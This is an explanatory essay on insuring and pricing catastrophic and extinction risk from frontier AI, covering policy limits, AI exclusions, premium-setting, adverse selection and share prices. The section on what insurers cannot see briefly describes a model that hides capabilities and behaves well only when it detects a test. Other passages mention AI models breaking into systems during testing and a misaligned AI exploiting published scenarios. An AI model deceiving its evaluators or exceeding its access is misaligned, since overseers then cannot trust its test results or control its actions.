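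Trout finds that the largest single liability and property policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits of a few billion dollars. Some companies stack several policies, so he puts the ceiling for one insured company at about $20 billion. American property and casualty insurers together had a surplus, the money they held beyond what they expected to owe, of about $1.1 trillion in 2023. Trout roughly estimates that they have promised to cover $30 trillion to $45 trillion in total, around 30 to 40 times their surplus, which is normal for a business that pools risks.

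Reinsurers worldwide hold another $735 billion, as Aon estimated in June 2025, though some of it backs the same risks as the American surplus. Even if both sums could go entirely to the victims of the accident that killed a million people, they would cover less than a fifth of the $10 trillion of harm, and insurers would have nothing left to pay for the year's fires, storms and car crashes.

Insurers have committed only a tiny part of this money to AI. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, offers a policy that covers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. CSIS reports the same maximum for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, and $25 million for another specialist, Armilla. OpenAI had obtained about $300 million of cover for new AI risks by October 2025, according to a *Financial Times*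 report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could. "It just doesn't exist on planet Earth," he said. His business gives him an interest in overstating the shortage.

Anthropic had no such interest, and it wrote much the same in its share prospectus. It warned that after a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate ...". The National Law Review quotes the passage, along with the company's description of the market for AI insurance as "nascent and evolving". Lawyers include many warnings in prospectuses so that investors cannot later claim they were not told of a risk, so this one is not evidence that a catastrophe is likely. But it goes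 further than the usual warning that a company's own policies might not cover its losses.

### What a policy limit does to the price

Most of the harm in a catastrophe therefore lies above the policy limit, *M*. The formula for the judgment-proof firm applies again, with *M* in place of the firm's assets. The insurer pays min(*L*, *M*) on a loss of *L*, and a fair premium covers the average of that payment.

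Here is how it works out for a developer with four made-up risks.

| Loss | Yearly chance | Expected harm | Expected payout, $50 million limit | Expected payout, $20 billion limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $100 million | 1% | $1 million | $500,000 | $1 million |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | $10 million | $50,000 | $10 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.01% | $100 million | $5,000 | $2 million |
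| All four | | $112 million | about $1.6 million | $14 million |

The fair premium for a policy with a $50 million limit is about $1.6 million a year, or just over 1% of the expected harm. Raising the limit to $20 billion increases the fair premium to an eighth of the expected harm.

A precaution that halved the chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe would be worth $50 million a year to society, but it would save the insurer with the $50 million limit only $2,500 a year. A discount of that size would not change any developer's plans, and the saving would not justify the cost of hiring engineers to check whether the developer had really reduced the danger.

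The same precautions may reduce large and small risks together. No commercial insurer could cover extinction, but Trout argues that if it shares causes with lesser catastrophes, work to prevent those should also make extinction less likely. If the developer halved all four risks in the table by improving its monitoring, the improvement would be worth $56 million a year to society, and an insurer with a $20 billion limit could cut the premium by $7 million. That discount is large enough to influence a decision, though it is only an eighth of what the improvement is worth. Insurers would still offer almost no discount for precautions that help only against the largest disasters.

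The developer bears losses above the policy limit until its assets run out, so insurance at these limits gives it very little additional reason to avoid a catastrophe.

Policies often limit the payout for each claim as well as for the whole year. Trout gives the example of a company with a $5 million limit per claim that suffers a data breach affecting 100,000 customers and leading to 50 lawsuits. The insurer pays at most $5 million in total because all the lawsuits come from one error. If one flaw in an AI model caused a catastrophe, the developer's policy might likewise pay no more than the limit for a single claim, regardless of the number of victims.

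This protects the developer's insurer much better than it protects the insurers of the companies that use the model, because each of those companies has its own policy and limit. For the 10,000 companies whose bill-paying went wrong, limits of $5 million each would total $50 billion.

### Insurers start to exclude AI

An insurer worried about that total can exclude AI from its policies. Most business policies were written before generative AI became common and neither cover nor exclude it by name, which the industry calls silent cover. The Hindustan Times article reports that Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this category. Silent cover does not encourage safety, because a company that uses AI recklessly pays the same premium as a careful one.

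By late 2025, three large American insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, had asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate policies, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. WR Berkley's proposed wording covered "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS notes that this wording would let an insurer refuse a claim merely because someone had alleged that AI was involved. AIG told regulators that it had no plans to use its exclusions yet but wanted the option.

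Standard forms made this easy for other insurers to copy. In January 2026, the data company Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes the policy language most American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes injury, property damage and defamation claims connected with generative AI from a company's general liability policy, which covers ordinary harm to outsiders. A narrower form removes defamation and similar claims but leaves physical harm covered. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces Verisk's definition of generative AI, which includes any system trained on data that can create content or responses, and therefore all the leading chatbots.

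These exclusions spread quickly through the regulatory system. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, searched filings in 49 states and the District of Columbia up to the end of July 2026. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* reports that the search found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, of which 2,369 were already in force. There had been none in mid-2025. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* gives 2,369 as the number filed, but that figure leaves out filings not yet in effect. CSIS cites a report that regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI.

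The counts exaggerate how far insurers have withdrawn. They are state-level records, so an insurer that files one form in 40 states can appear 40 times. The Verisk forms are also optional, and an AIG spokesman said the company adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law still described the rollout of AI exclusions as limited. The filings show that many insurers want the option to exclude AI from their policies, but not how many customers have lost cover.

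Insurers' reluctance to cover some AI risks doesn't prove that they fear correlated losses. They have other motives, including a surge in AI lawsuits and the lack of past losses from which to set a premium. A defamation suit over one chatbot's answer, for example, is an ordinary loss unrelated to other policyholders. But the industry does worry about correlation, and the insurer Chubb tells customers that AI may make losses "more correlated and systemic". Insurers are also competing hard to cover AI data centers, which Aon calls the insurance market's biggest opportunity ever. That could be because a fire in one data center doesn't spread to the others, but insurers also know far more about fires than about rogue software.

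For catastrophes, the older exclusions matter more. Trout considers it almost guaranteed that existing policies exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Wars and long blackouts hurt many policyholders at once, so insurers have good reason to avoid covering them. If a hostile government used an AI model to shut down a power grid, insurers could cite the war and infrastructure exclusions without mentioning AI.

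An exclusion can improve a company's incentives by removing moral hazard, provided the company can afford to pay for its own AI losses. CSIS worries that exclusions will discourage businesses from using AI, since many customers refuse to deal with an uninsured supplier. That would act as a crude price on AI, but it would fall mainly on the companies that use the models, while the developers can carry on uninsured. Anthropic used its own money towards a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' funds for future lawsuits. There is no sign that either developer has held back a model for lack of insurance.

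### Could the market grow into the risk?

Some people in the industry expect the shortage to ease. Nick Studer, who runs the insurance brokerage at Marsh, told the *Journal* that there was too little capacity for the risks of the AI boom, "but that is changing". In the autumn of 2026 he wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and warned that Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if they excluded it.

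Insurers are also introducing new products. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026. Cowbell, a cyber insurer, announced a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents, available from January 2027. It covers misdirected transactions, runaway usage bills and some bodily injury claims, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. These policies should help with ordinary insurable losses, but Bloomberg Law found that some AI policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most frontier models.

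A small policy may still have some value as a safety check. Insurers often test a model in simulations before they agree to cover it, so a developer that obtains even $50 million of cover has let an outsider examine its product. The insurer will look more closely the more it stands to lose.

Optimists usually point to cyber insurance. The first policies appeared in the late 1990s with narrow terms and very low limits. General insurers then excluded cyber losses from their ordinary policies, and specialists sold separate cover. Insurers got the claims records they needed from large data breaches between 2013 and 2017, including those at Target and Equifax, and American companies came to spend several billion dollars a year on cyber premiums. AI insurance seems to be following the same sequence, with exclusions first and specialist products later.

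The cyber market took about 20 years to get there. If the largest AI policy doubled every year from $50 million, it would take almost nine years to reach $20 billion. Insurers can raise money faster than that when a business looks profitable, but $20 billion is the most they offer a company even for risks they have covered for decades.

CSIS doubts that AI insurance can develop as cyber insurance did, arguing that a breach at one company does not spread to everyone else with the same software. The CrowdStrike outage, which CSIS itself mentions, suggests that the difference between the two risks is smaller than CSIS claims. Cyber insurers have also faced correlated losses, and they have refused to cover some of the worst. The law firm Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that policies now widely exclude attacks backed by governments, following bulletins that Lloyd's of London issued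 in 2022 and 2024. A mature AI insurance market might likewise pay most claims reliably but exclude the few that could ruin it. Private insurers agreed to cover part of the risk of nuclear accidents and terrorism only after governments took on the largest losses.

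## Setting a premium without a record of losses

An insurer with enough capital to pay for an AI catastrophe would still have to decide what to charge. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions for a risk that private insurers can cover, and one is that somebody can assess how likely a loss is and how large it would be. A car insurer does this from past claims, but nobody has yet made a claim for an AI catastrophe.

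### How an underwriter builds a premium

An underwriter, the person who decides whether to cover a risk and at what price, adds up several costs:

premium = *pL* + *kK* + *u* + expenses.

The first term is the expected loss, where *p* is the chance of a claim and *L* is its average size. The second is the cost of capital, where *K* is the money the insurer sets aside for bad years and *k* is the return its investors want on it. The loading, *u*, is an extra charge in case the estimates are too low.

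Each part of the premium requires different information. Estimating the expected loss requires either past claims or a good model of how accidents happen. The capital depends on how bad the worst year could be, and the loading depends on how wrong the estimates might be. A car insurer can get all of this from its claims records.

Suppose an AI developer wants a policy with a $20 billion limit against a disaster big enough to use all of it. The insurer has plenty of unrelated business, so it sets aside only $4 billion for this policy, at a cost of $400 million a year.

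| Estimated yearly chance | Expected loss | Expected loss plus capital cost | Fall in expected loss if the risk halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $2 million | $402 million | $1 million |
| 0.1% | $20 million | $420 million | $10 million |
| 1% | $200 million | $600 million | $100 million |
| 10% | $2 billion | $2.4 billion | $1 billion |

If experts' estimates of the probability range from 0.01% to 10%, the expected loss could be anywhere from $2 million to $2 billion, and the discount for safety varies just as much. An insurer that believes the lowest estimate would charge a premium of $402 million, almost all of it for capital, and could take off only $1 million for a developer that halved the risk.

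The table holds the capital fixed, but the capital an insurer needs also depends on the probability of disaster. Considering this policy alone, an insurer that wants to survive all but one year in 200 would need capital if the chance of disaster were 1%, but none if it were 0.1%.

A few years without a catastrophe would let insurers rule out only high estimates of the risk. Suppose ten developers go five years without one, which makes 50 developer-years. If each developer's chance of a catastrophe were 10% a year, a run that long would happen only about 0.5% of the time, so insurers could discard that estimate. But it would happen 61% of the time if the chance were 1%, and almost always if it were 0.01%. To be 95% confident that the annual chance is below *p*, insurers need about 3/*p* developer-years without a catastrophe. For a chance of 0.1%, that is 3,000 developer-years, or three centuries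 with ten developers.

Insurers will sometimes quote a price anyway. From conversations with them, Trout concluded that a few might cover a frontier developer's catastrophic risks up to a few hundred million dollars, for 6% to 10% of the limit each year. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. Insurers usually aim to pay out about half their premiums in claims, so those prices would imply a total loss every 20 to 33 years. But much of the price probably covers capital and uncertainty instead. Trout doubts that the market would offer much more than $500 million in coverage at any price.

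### Old data and new models

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that insurers of frontier AI cannot start small and offer more cover as claims come in, as cyber insurers did, because the claims will be out of date. The length of task AI agents can complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy. An insurer pricing a policy in January 2026 would have set the premium three months before Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser.

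Past claims can even suggest that risk is falling when it is rising. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80% over that period. Meanwhile, the largest losses seem to have grown. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false AI-generated statements, which it said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and families were bringing wrongful-death suits against AI companies. An insurer that set premiums by the incident rate alone would have cut them while the possible losses were rising. Trout and colleagues warn, however, that the incident data are too noisy to support strong conclusions.

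One proposal is for insurers to set premiums using test results instead of past losses, much as a cyber insurer might hire people to attack a client's network and see whether they get in. Testing would give the insurer information about the current model, but only about the dangers the tests can detect.

### The lowest bid wins

Competition makes pricing mistakes worse. Suppose five insurers bid for a policy with a true expected loss of $200 million. Their estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of $80 million. If each insurer bids its estimate and the developer takes the lowest bid, the winning bid will average about $107 million. With ten bidders, it will average about $77 million. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winning insurer is usually the one that has underestimated the risk most.

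A car insurer that charges too little finds out within a year or so, but an insurer that underprices a 1% annual chance of catastrophe has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. All that time, it looks better run than the rivals it undercut. Trout expects insurers in a new AI market to cut prices to win customers and collect data, and mostly to wait and see what losses occur.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites research suggesting that insurers add an uncertainty loading partly to protect themselves from the winner's curse. In the five-bidder example, each insurer would need to add about $93 million to its own estimate for the winner to break even. But an insurer that adds the full amount will often lose the policy to one that doesn't.

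The same paper argues that insurance could restrain overconfident developers, who suffer from a winner's curse of their own, by turning an uncertain future cost into an annual premium. But if developers can choose their insurer, they will tend to choose one that shares their optimism.

### What the insurer cannot see

A developer also knows more about its safeguards than its insurer does. Suppose two developers want the $20 billion policy. One has a 0.5% chance of disaster and the other 1.5%, but the insurer can't tell which is which, so it charges each $200 million, the average of their expected losses. The safer developer may refuse to pay $200 million for cover worth $100 million. That would leave the insurer with only the riskier developer, whose cover should cost $300 million. This is adverse selection, the tendency of insurance to attract the worst risks when everyone pays the same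 price.

Safeguards vary a lot between developers. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from models of similar ability. The results differed greatly, apparently because some companies had much better protections than others. The tests that some insurers already run before covering a model could reveal such differences.

Even the developer may not know whether a model poses some of the worst dangers. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues point out in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that tests cannot fully reveal the risks of a model with concealed capabilities, including one that deceives its testers. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its developer could honestly report excellent results and receive a discount for safety that the model does not have. This is a serious problem for setting premiums from test scores instead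 of claims records.

### When the average depends on the cutoff

Even if insurers agreed on the chance of an AI disaster, they would need to know how large it might be. Suppose that once an accident has done at least *m* = $1 billion of harm, the chance that the loss exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)ᵃ. A small *a* means a fat tail, in which enormous losses remain fairly likely. If the analyst ignores any loss above a cutoff *H*, the average is

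*m* + ∫(*m*/*x*)ᵃ *dx*, taken from *m* to *H*.

If *a* is greater than 1, the average approaches a finite limit as the cutoff rises. If *a* is 1 or less, the average keeps growing without bound, so the expected loss is infinite.

| Value of *a* | Average loss, cut at $20 billion | Cut at $1 trillion | Cut at $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.95 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 1 | $4 billion | $7.9 billion | $12.5 billion |
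| 0.5 | $7.9 billion | $62 billion | $631 billion |

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, made this problem famous in a 2009 paper on climate change, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He asked how much people should give up today to guarantee themselves a little more consumption in the future. The answer depends on the average of *C*^(−*η*), where *C* is future consumption and *η* measures how much more an extra dollar is worth to people when they are poor. His "dismal theorem" shows that, under certain conditions,

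E[*C*^(−*η*)] = ∞.

The fat tail in Weitzman's model comes from a shortage of data. With only a few observations, an analyst cannot rule out that outcomes vary far more widely than they have so far. As consumption approaches zero, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than the probability of the outcome falls, so the worst cases dominate the average. Taken literally, the model implies that society should pay almost anything for a little protection. Weitzman avoided that conclusion by capping how bad the worst outcome could be, but the answer then depended on the cap.

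William Nordhaus of Yale replied the same year, in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, that the result holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the average can be finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works.

Nordhaus's reply resolves the problem of an infinite expected loss, but it doesn't establish where to put the cutoff. Financial losses cannot exceed everything people own, so the expected loss in dollars must be finite. But in the last row of the table, raising the cutoff from $1 trillion to $100 trillion multiplies the average loss by ten, and there is no record of AI disasters to show which row is right.

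An insurer has an easier problem because its policy limit sets the cutoff. With a $20 billion limit, its average payout after an accident is between about $2 billion and $8 billion in all three rows. The insurer can set a premium despite this fourfold range, but only because someone else bears the losses above $20 billion.

### Four risks with little history

The best evidence that insurers could price AI risk is that they have priced other rare disasters. Trout reviewed four such cases and judged them mostly by the insurer's loss ratio, which is the claims it pays as a share of its premiums. A ratio above 90% suggests that the insurer charged too little or had an unusually bad year.

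Nuclear insurance is the most encouraging example. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to cover harm to the public from reactor accidents. They had very few accidents to learn from, so they sent engineers to inspect each plant and added a surcharge for the riskier ones. A 1981 study calculated from the premiums that insurers were assuming serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of operation. A government study had estimated once in 20,000 years. In 1992, a review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer to the real rate.

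The evidence is more limited than it appears. The insurers may have seemed to foresee the risk partly because they charged extra for uncertainty. The review tested how often reactor cores were damaged, but the cost of a catastrophe depends on how much radiation escapes and where it goes. The pool's policy limits protected it from the largest losses, and after inflation it offers little more cover than it did in 1957.

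Insurers badly underpriced terrorism before September 11, 2001. American insurers usually included it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then refused to cover terrorism or raised their prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Insurers have since developed models of terrorist attacks. Trout says underwriters regard these models as very uncertain but better than nothing. No attack as large as those of September 11 has tested insurers' prices since.

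Life insurers had planned for a pandemic using records of past epidemics and models of how diseases spread, and they coped fairly well with COVID-19. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not expected long lockdowns, and many thought their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise. Even the life insurers' success is a weak precedent for AI, because they had data on earlier epidemics.

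Cyber insurers have been profitable in most years. In 2017, the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet the industry's loss ratio that year was only 32.4%. Losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes mainly to criminals exploiting the pandemic. He concludes that insurers have priced catastrophic cyber risk fairly well, helped by exclusions and low limits on the worst scenarios. That conclusion seems premature, because the worst losses are rare and could be much larger. One 2023 estimate put the insured American losses from a once-in-250-years cyber catastrophe at $30 billion, ten times the cost of NotPetya. Such an event has only about a 4% chance of occurring in any given decade, so a decade of healthy profits is weak evidence that insurers have charged enough to cover it.

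Trout explains the mixed record by arguing that insurers do well with dangers they have recognized, even when the probabilities are uncertain, and badly with dangers they never considered. On that view, insurers are better placed to price AI risk than they were to price terrorism in 2001, because experts have been describing AI disasters for years. But insurers had already paid for terrorist attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars before 2001, and they still failed to imagine one on the scale of September 11. They could likewise know that AI might cause a catastrophe and fail to imagine how large it would be.

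### Writing the disasters first

Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to make insurers consider more of these dangers in advance. They take their model from the US Treasury, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. One exercise described a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, including the wind direction. Their version for AI would work like this:

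1. An agency, which could be a government body, a charity or an insurer, writes a detailed story of an AI disaster, such as a terrorist using a chemistry model to help make a nerve agent and releasing it on the New York subway. The story includes points at which someone could have prevented the attack.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such a disaster would happen (*λ*) and how much it would cost on average (*ξ*).
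3. Meanwhile, the underwriters keep updating their estimates for disasters that have actually happened.
4. The agency multiplies *λ* by *ξ* for each kind of disaster and adds up the results.
5. It publishes the story and the new estimates.
6. It writes another story and repeats the process for as long as the benefits exceed the cost.

A disaster with a 0.1% yearly chance and an average cost of $50 billion would add $50 million to the expected annual loss, but analysts who consider only past events would count it as zero.

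Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and underwriters separate because a vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is. An underwriter who did not help write the story is freer to decide that the event will almost certainly never happen. The researchers therefore expect the process to correct exaggerated fears as well as complacency.

They also acknowledge several weaknesses. There is no real disaster to check the underwriters' answers against. Writers may keep returning to familiar or dramatic stories, and there will be dangers that nobody thinks of. Real disasters may come in clusters, whereas the basic model treats them as independent. Publishing the stories could help terrorists, or even a misaligned AI system, choose an attack that nobody had prepared for, so some stories might have to stay secret.

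The proposal would probably give insurers a better list of possible disasters, but it would do less to settle how likely they are. In the Treasury's exercise, insurers mainly estimate what an attack would cost, which they can work out from property values and payrolls. Estimating how often an attack would happen brings back the original disagreement. The mathematical model also assumes that underwriters' errors about the size of losses average out to zero and that the expected loss is finite. Without past disasters to check their estimates against, underwriters could all err in the same direction.

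### Which precautions deserve a discount?

An insurer can stay in business if its premiums are right on average, but to make developers safer, it also has to charge less to those who take precautions that work. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (August 2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff warn that cyber insurers have struggled to identify which precautions reduce losses, even with real claims to study. According to Trout's account of their work, they expect AI premiums to depend largely on easily checked facts, such as a company's size and the industry where its products are used. A careful developer and a careless one of similar size could then pay about the same.

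Insurers have sometimes done better. In the 1980s, American anesthesiologists and their insurers began studying malpractice claims to find out why patients were dying. Trout and colleagues report that doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices got 15% to 25% off their premiums, and that deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. But the researchers had many similar accidents to compare, so their approach might work for an AI agent that repeatedly deletes customers' files, but not for a disaster that has never happened.

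Trout replies to Schwarcz and Wolff that an insurer can require a precaution without knowing exactly what it is worth. Cyber insurers often refuse to cover companies that don't use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. An AI insurer could likewise require defenses against hidden instructions that hijack a model. Such requirements work best for attacks that people already understand.

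He also argues that a crude premium is better than none. If developers are releasing models too quickly, a charge that grows with their business could slow them down even if it doesn't reward care. But the charge would have to be large. A $420 million premium, the figure for a 0.1% chance of disaster, would be only about 1.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the rate it reported for the first half of 2026.

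## Extinction leaves no claimant, no payer and no price signal

More capital and better risk estimates would let insurers cover more of the harm from a catastrophe, but they would not help insure against extinction, because nobody would be left to receive compensation.

### After the last claimant

When someone dies in an accident, relatives or the estate can usually sue. After extinction, nobody would be left to sue, hear the case or pay damages. A developer estimating the damages it might owe should therefore enter zero for extinction, however rich it is.

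Insurance premiums also fail to reflect the risk of extinction, because nobody can file a claim after one. In principle, the risk even makes cover slightly cheaper. If there is a 1% chance that everyone dies on the first day of a policy, the insurer's expected payout on every other risk falls by 1%. A catastrophe bond releases its buyers' money after a disaster, but after an extinction there would be nobody left to receive it.

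Governments back private insurers for terrorism and nuclear accidents, partly because they know they would help the victims anyway. A government that expects to pay has a financial reason to charge for the risk in advance. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that this reason disappears with extinction, since governments are judgment-proof too. They would need another motive to address extinction risk, such as protecting their citizens' lives.

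Survivors of a disaster that destroyed the courts and the currency could not collect anything either.

The only payments left to consider are those made before the disaster. A share price can fall years before a lawsuit, so it might seem able to penalize a company in advance, which damages cannot do.

### What a share price can register

Suppose there is a probability *q* that humanity dies out, in which case every asset pays nothing. If a company's shares would be worth *V* today were survival certain, their price is

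*P* = (1 − *q*)*V*.

The same factor applies to every company, so it cancels when an investor compares two of them:

(1 − *q*)*V*₁ / (1 − *q*)*V*₂ = *V*₁ / *V*₂.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026) derive a more general version in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* In standard theory, the price of an asset is its average payoff across all possible futures, with each future weighted by how much investors would value an extra dollar there. A future in which everyone is dead has zero weight. The relative price of two assets that pay on the same date therefore depends only on investors' beliefs about futures with people in them.

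If the chance of extinction is 1% a year, a payment due next year loses 1% of its value and a payment due in 30 years loses about 26%. Share prices would therefore fall more for companies whose profits lie far in the future than for companies that pay out soon. This discount applies to a railway as much as to an AI developer, regardless of which company is causing the danger.

Here is a made-up market with a 5% chance of extinction, to which one developer contributes four percentage points and another contributes one.

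| Company | Risk it adds | Value if survival were certain | Price | Gain if the reckless developer halves its risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless developer | 4 points | $1.5 trillion | $1.425 trillion | $30 billion |
| Careful developer | 1 point | $1 trillion | $950 billion | $20 billion |
| Supermarket chain | None | $500 billion | $475 billion | $10 billion |

All three trade 5% below what they would otherwise be worth. The reckless developer's shares carry no extra discount, because owning them is no riskier than owning the supermarket's. An investor who worries about extinction and sells them to buy the supermarket's still gets nothing if it happens. The sale doesn't make extinction less likely either, because someone else now owns the shares and the developer carries on as before. If enough people sold for ethical reasons, the price would dip, and investors without those concerns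 could buy the shares for less than they were worth.

The last column shows a second problem. The reckless developer would pay the whole cost of halving its risk, but half the gain in market value would go to the other two companies' shareholders.

A developer's share price can rise when the developer makes extinction more likely. Suppose releasing a model early would add 2% to the reckless developer's value in the futures where people survive, but raise the chance of extinction from 5% to 6%. Its price would rise by about $13 billion, to 94% of $1.53 trillion.

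### Fifteen billion dollars against 800 trillion

Cutting *q* by one percentage point is worth $15 billion to the shareholders of a company that would be worth $1.5 trillion if humanity were sure to survive. At $10 million per life, eight billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion, so the same cut is worth $800 trillion to everyone alive. The share price therefore captures less than one part in 50,000 of the benefit, before counting anyone not yet born.

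The $800 trillion is roughly seven years of the world's output, far more than people could actually pay, and it relies on figures like $10 million per life, which come from what people in rich countries give up to avoid small risks. Even at $1 million per life, the benefit would be $80 trillion, more than 5,000 times the shareholders' gain.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models extinction risk and growth. It finds that society underinvests significantly in AI safety even under fairly conservative assumptions, though the results are extremely sensitive to how much people dislike risk.

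Investors who own a slice of every company would capture the gains that spill over to the supermarket. But if all the world's companies were worth $150 trillion and had the same owners, one percentage point would be worth $1.5 trillion to them, or about 0.2% of $800 trillion. Most of what people would lose in an extinction is not an asset anyone can sell.

### Founders and investors would die too

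The people who run and finance AI developers would die in an extinction along with everyone else, so perhaps their wish to stay alive already gives them all the reason for caution they need, even without the threat of a lawsuit.

This is a powerful reply for a small shareholder. Someone with $10,000 in the $1.5 trillion company gains $100 in share value when *q* falls by one percentage point. If she values her own life at $10 million, the same reduction is worth another $100,000 to her, so she would give up her entire holding for it. But selling her shares would not reduce the risk, and she has too few votes to change how the company is run.

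The founders have more control, and much more to lose from caution. Suppose one owns 2% of the company, a stake of $30 billion, and values his own life at $10 billion. A one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk is worth $300 million to him for his shares and $100 million for his own survival. Since he bears 2% of whatever the company spends, he would approve a precaution costing up to $20 billion. If he considered only his shares, his limit would be $15 billion. If he valued his life at $100 billion, his limit would be $65 billion.

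These valuations are guesses, and a founder with $30 billion might hardly notice losing some of it. Self-preservation could well stop him from taking a large and obvious risk of killing everyone, but it gives him much less reason to pay for small reductions in that risk. Cutting *q* by a hundredth of a percentage point would be worth $8 trillion to humanity at $10 million per life, but only $1 million to a founder who valued his own life at $10 billion.

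Optimism further weakens a founder's motive to pay for safety. If he thinks a safety measure would reduce the risk by only a hundredth as much as it really would, he has a hundredth of the reason to pay for it. He may also hope that advanced AI will cure the diseases that would otherwise kill him, in which case delaying it could shorten his life.

A founder who wants to survive can still have a reason to race if he thinks his rival's model would be more dangerous than his own. Suppose he believes that his company's first superhuman model would carry a 5% chance of extinction and his rival's a 10% chance. If he races, he has a 60% chance of finishing first, so the overall risk is 7%. If he stops, the rival wins and the risk is 10%. Racing looks like the safer choice, although both would be safer if they stopped together. The rival's founder may reach the same conclusion because he believes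 his own company is the careful one, and at least one of them must be wrong.

This account fits what people at the companies say and do better than simple indifference to death does. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a researcher left Anthropic warning that AI developers were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a coordinated slowdown, which he would not need if Anthropic had no rivals, and the heads of rival companies echoed him.

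Some evidence points the other way. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back a new model after it did badly in safety evaluations, which shows that a developer can accept a delay without a court order. This is weak evidence of self-preservation, though, because AI models had already broken into other companies' systems during testing, and a developer might want to prevent more break-ins for ordinary commercial reasons.

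### Would fear of extinction raise interest rates?

The factor (1 − *q*) cancels when investors compare one asset with another, but not when they compare an asset with spending the money today. Someone who expects the world to end within 30 years has no use for a bond that pays in 30 years, and might prefer to spend the money now.

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue, to the contrary, that real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would be high if investors took AI extinction seriously. People who expected to die would save less and borrow more, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings. Investors who expected AI to make everyone rich would also save less and borrow more, because an extra dollar would matter less to them later than now.

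The simplest form of their model is the Ramsey rule,

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how impatient people are, *g* is the growth of consumption and *σ* measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. With *σ* at 1, impatience of 1% and growth of 1%, the interest rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, it would be 31%. A yearly chance of extinction works like extra impatience, so a 5% chance would raise the rate from 2% to about 7%.

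The evidence mostly concerns growth. It draws on inflation-linked bonds, which pay a return on top of inflation, and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. When forecasters raised their estimate of long-run growth by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by about half a point on average, but changes in expected growth explained no more than 10% of the changes in rates.

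Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals for the extinction half of their thesis. People in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their expected lives. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But Chow and colleagues accept that a change in individual saving does not necessarily move interest rates across an economy.

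In the online post that grew into the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

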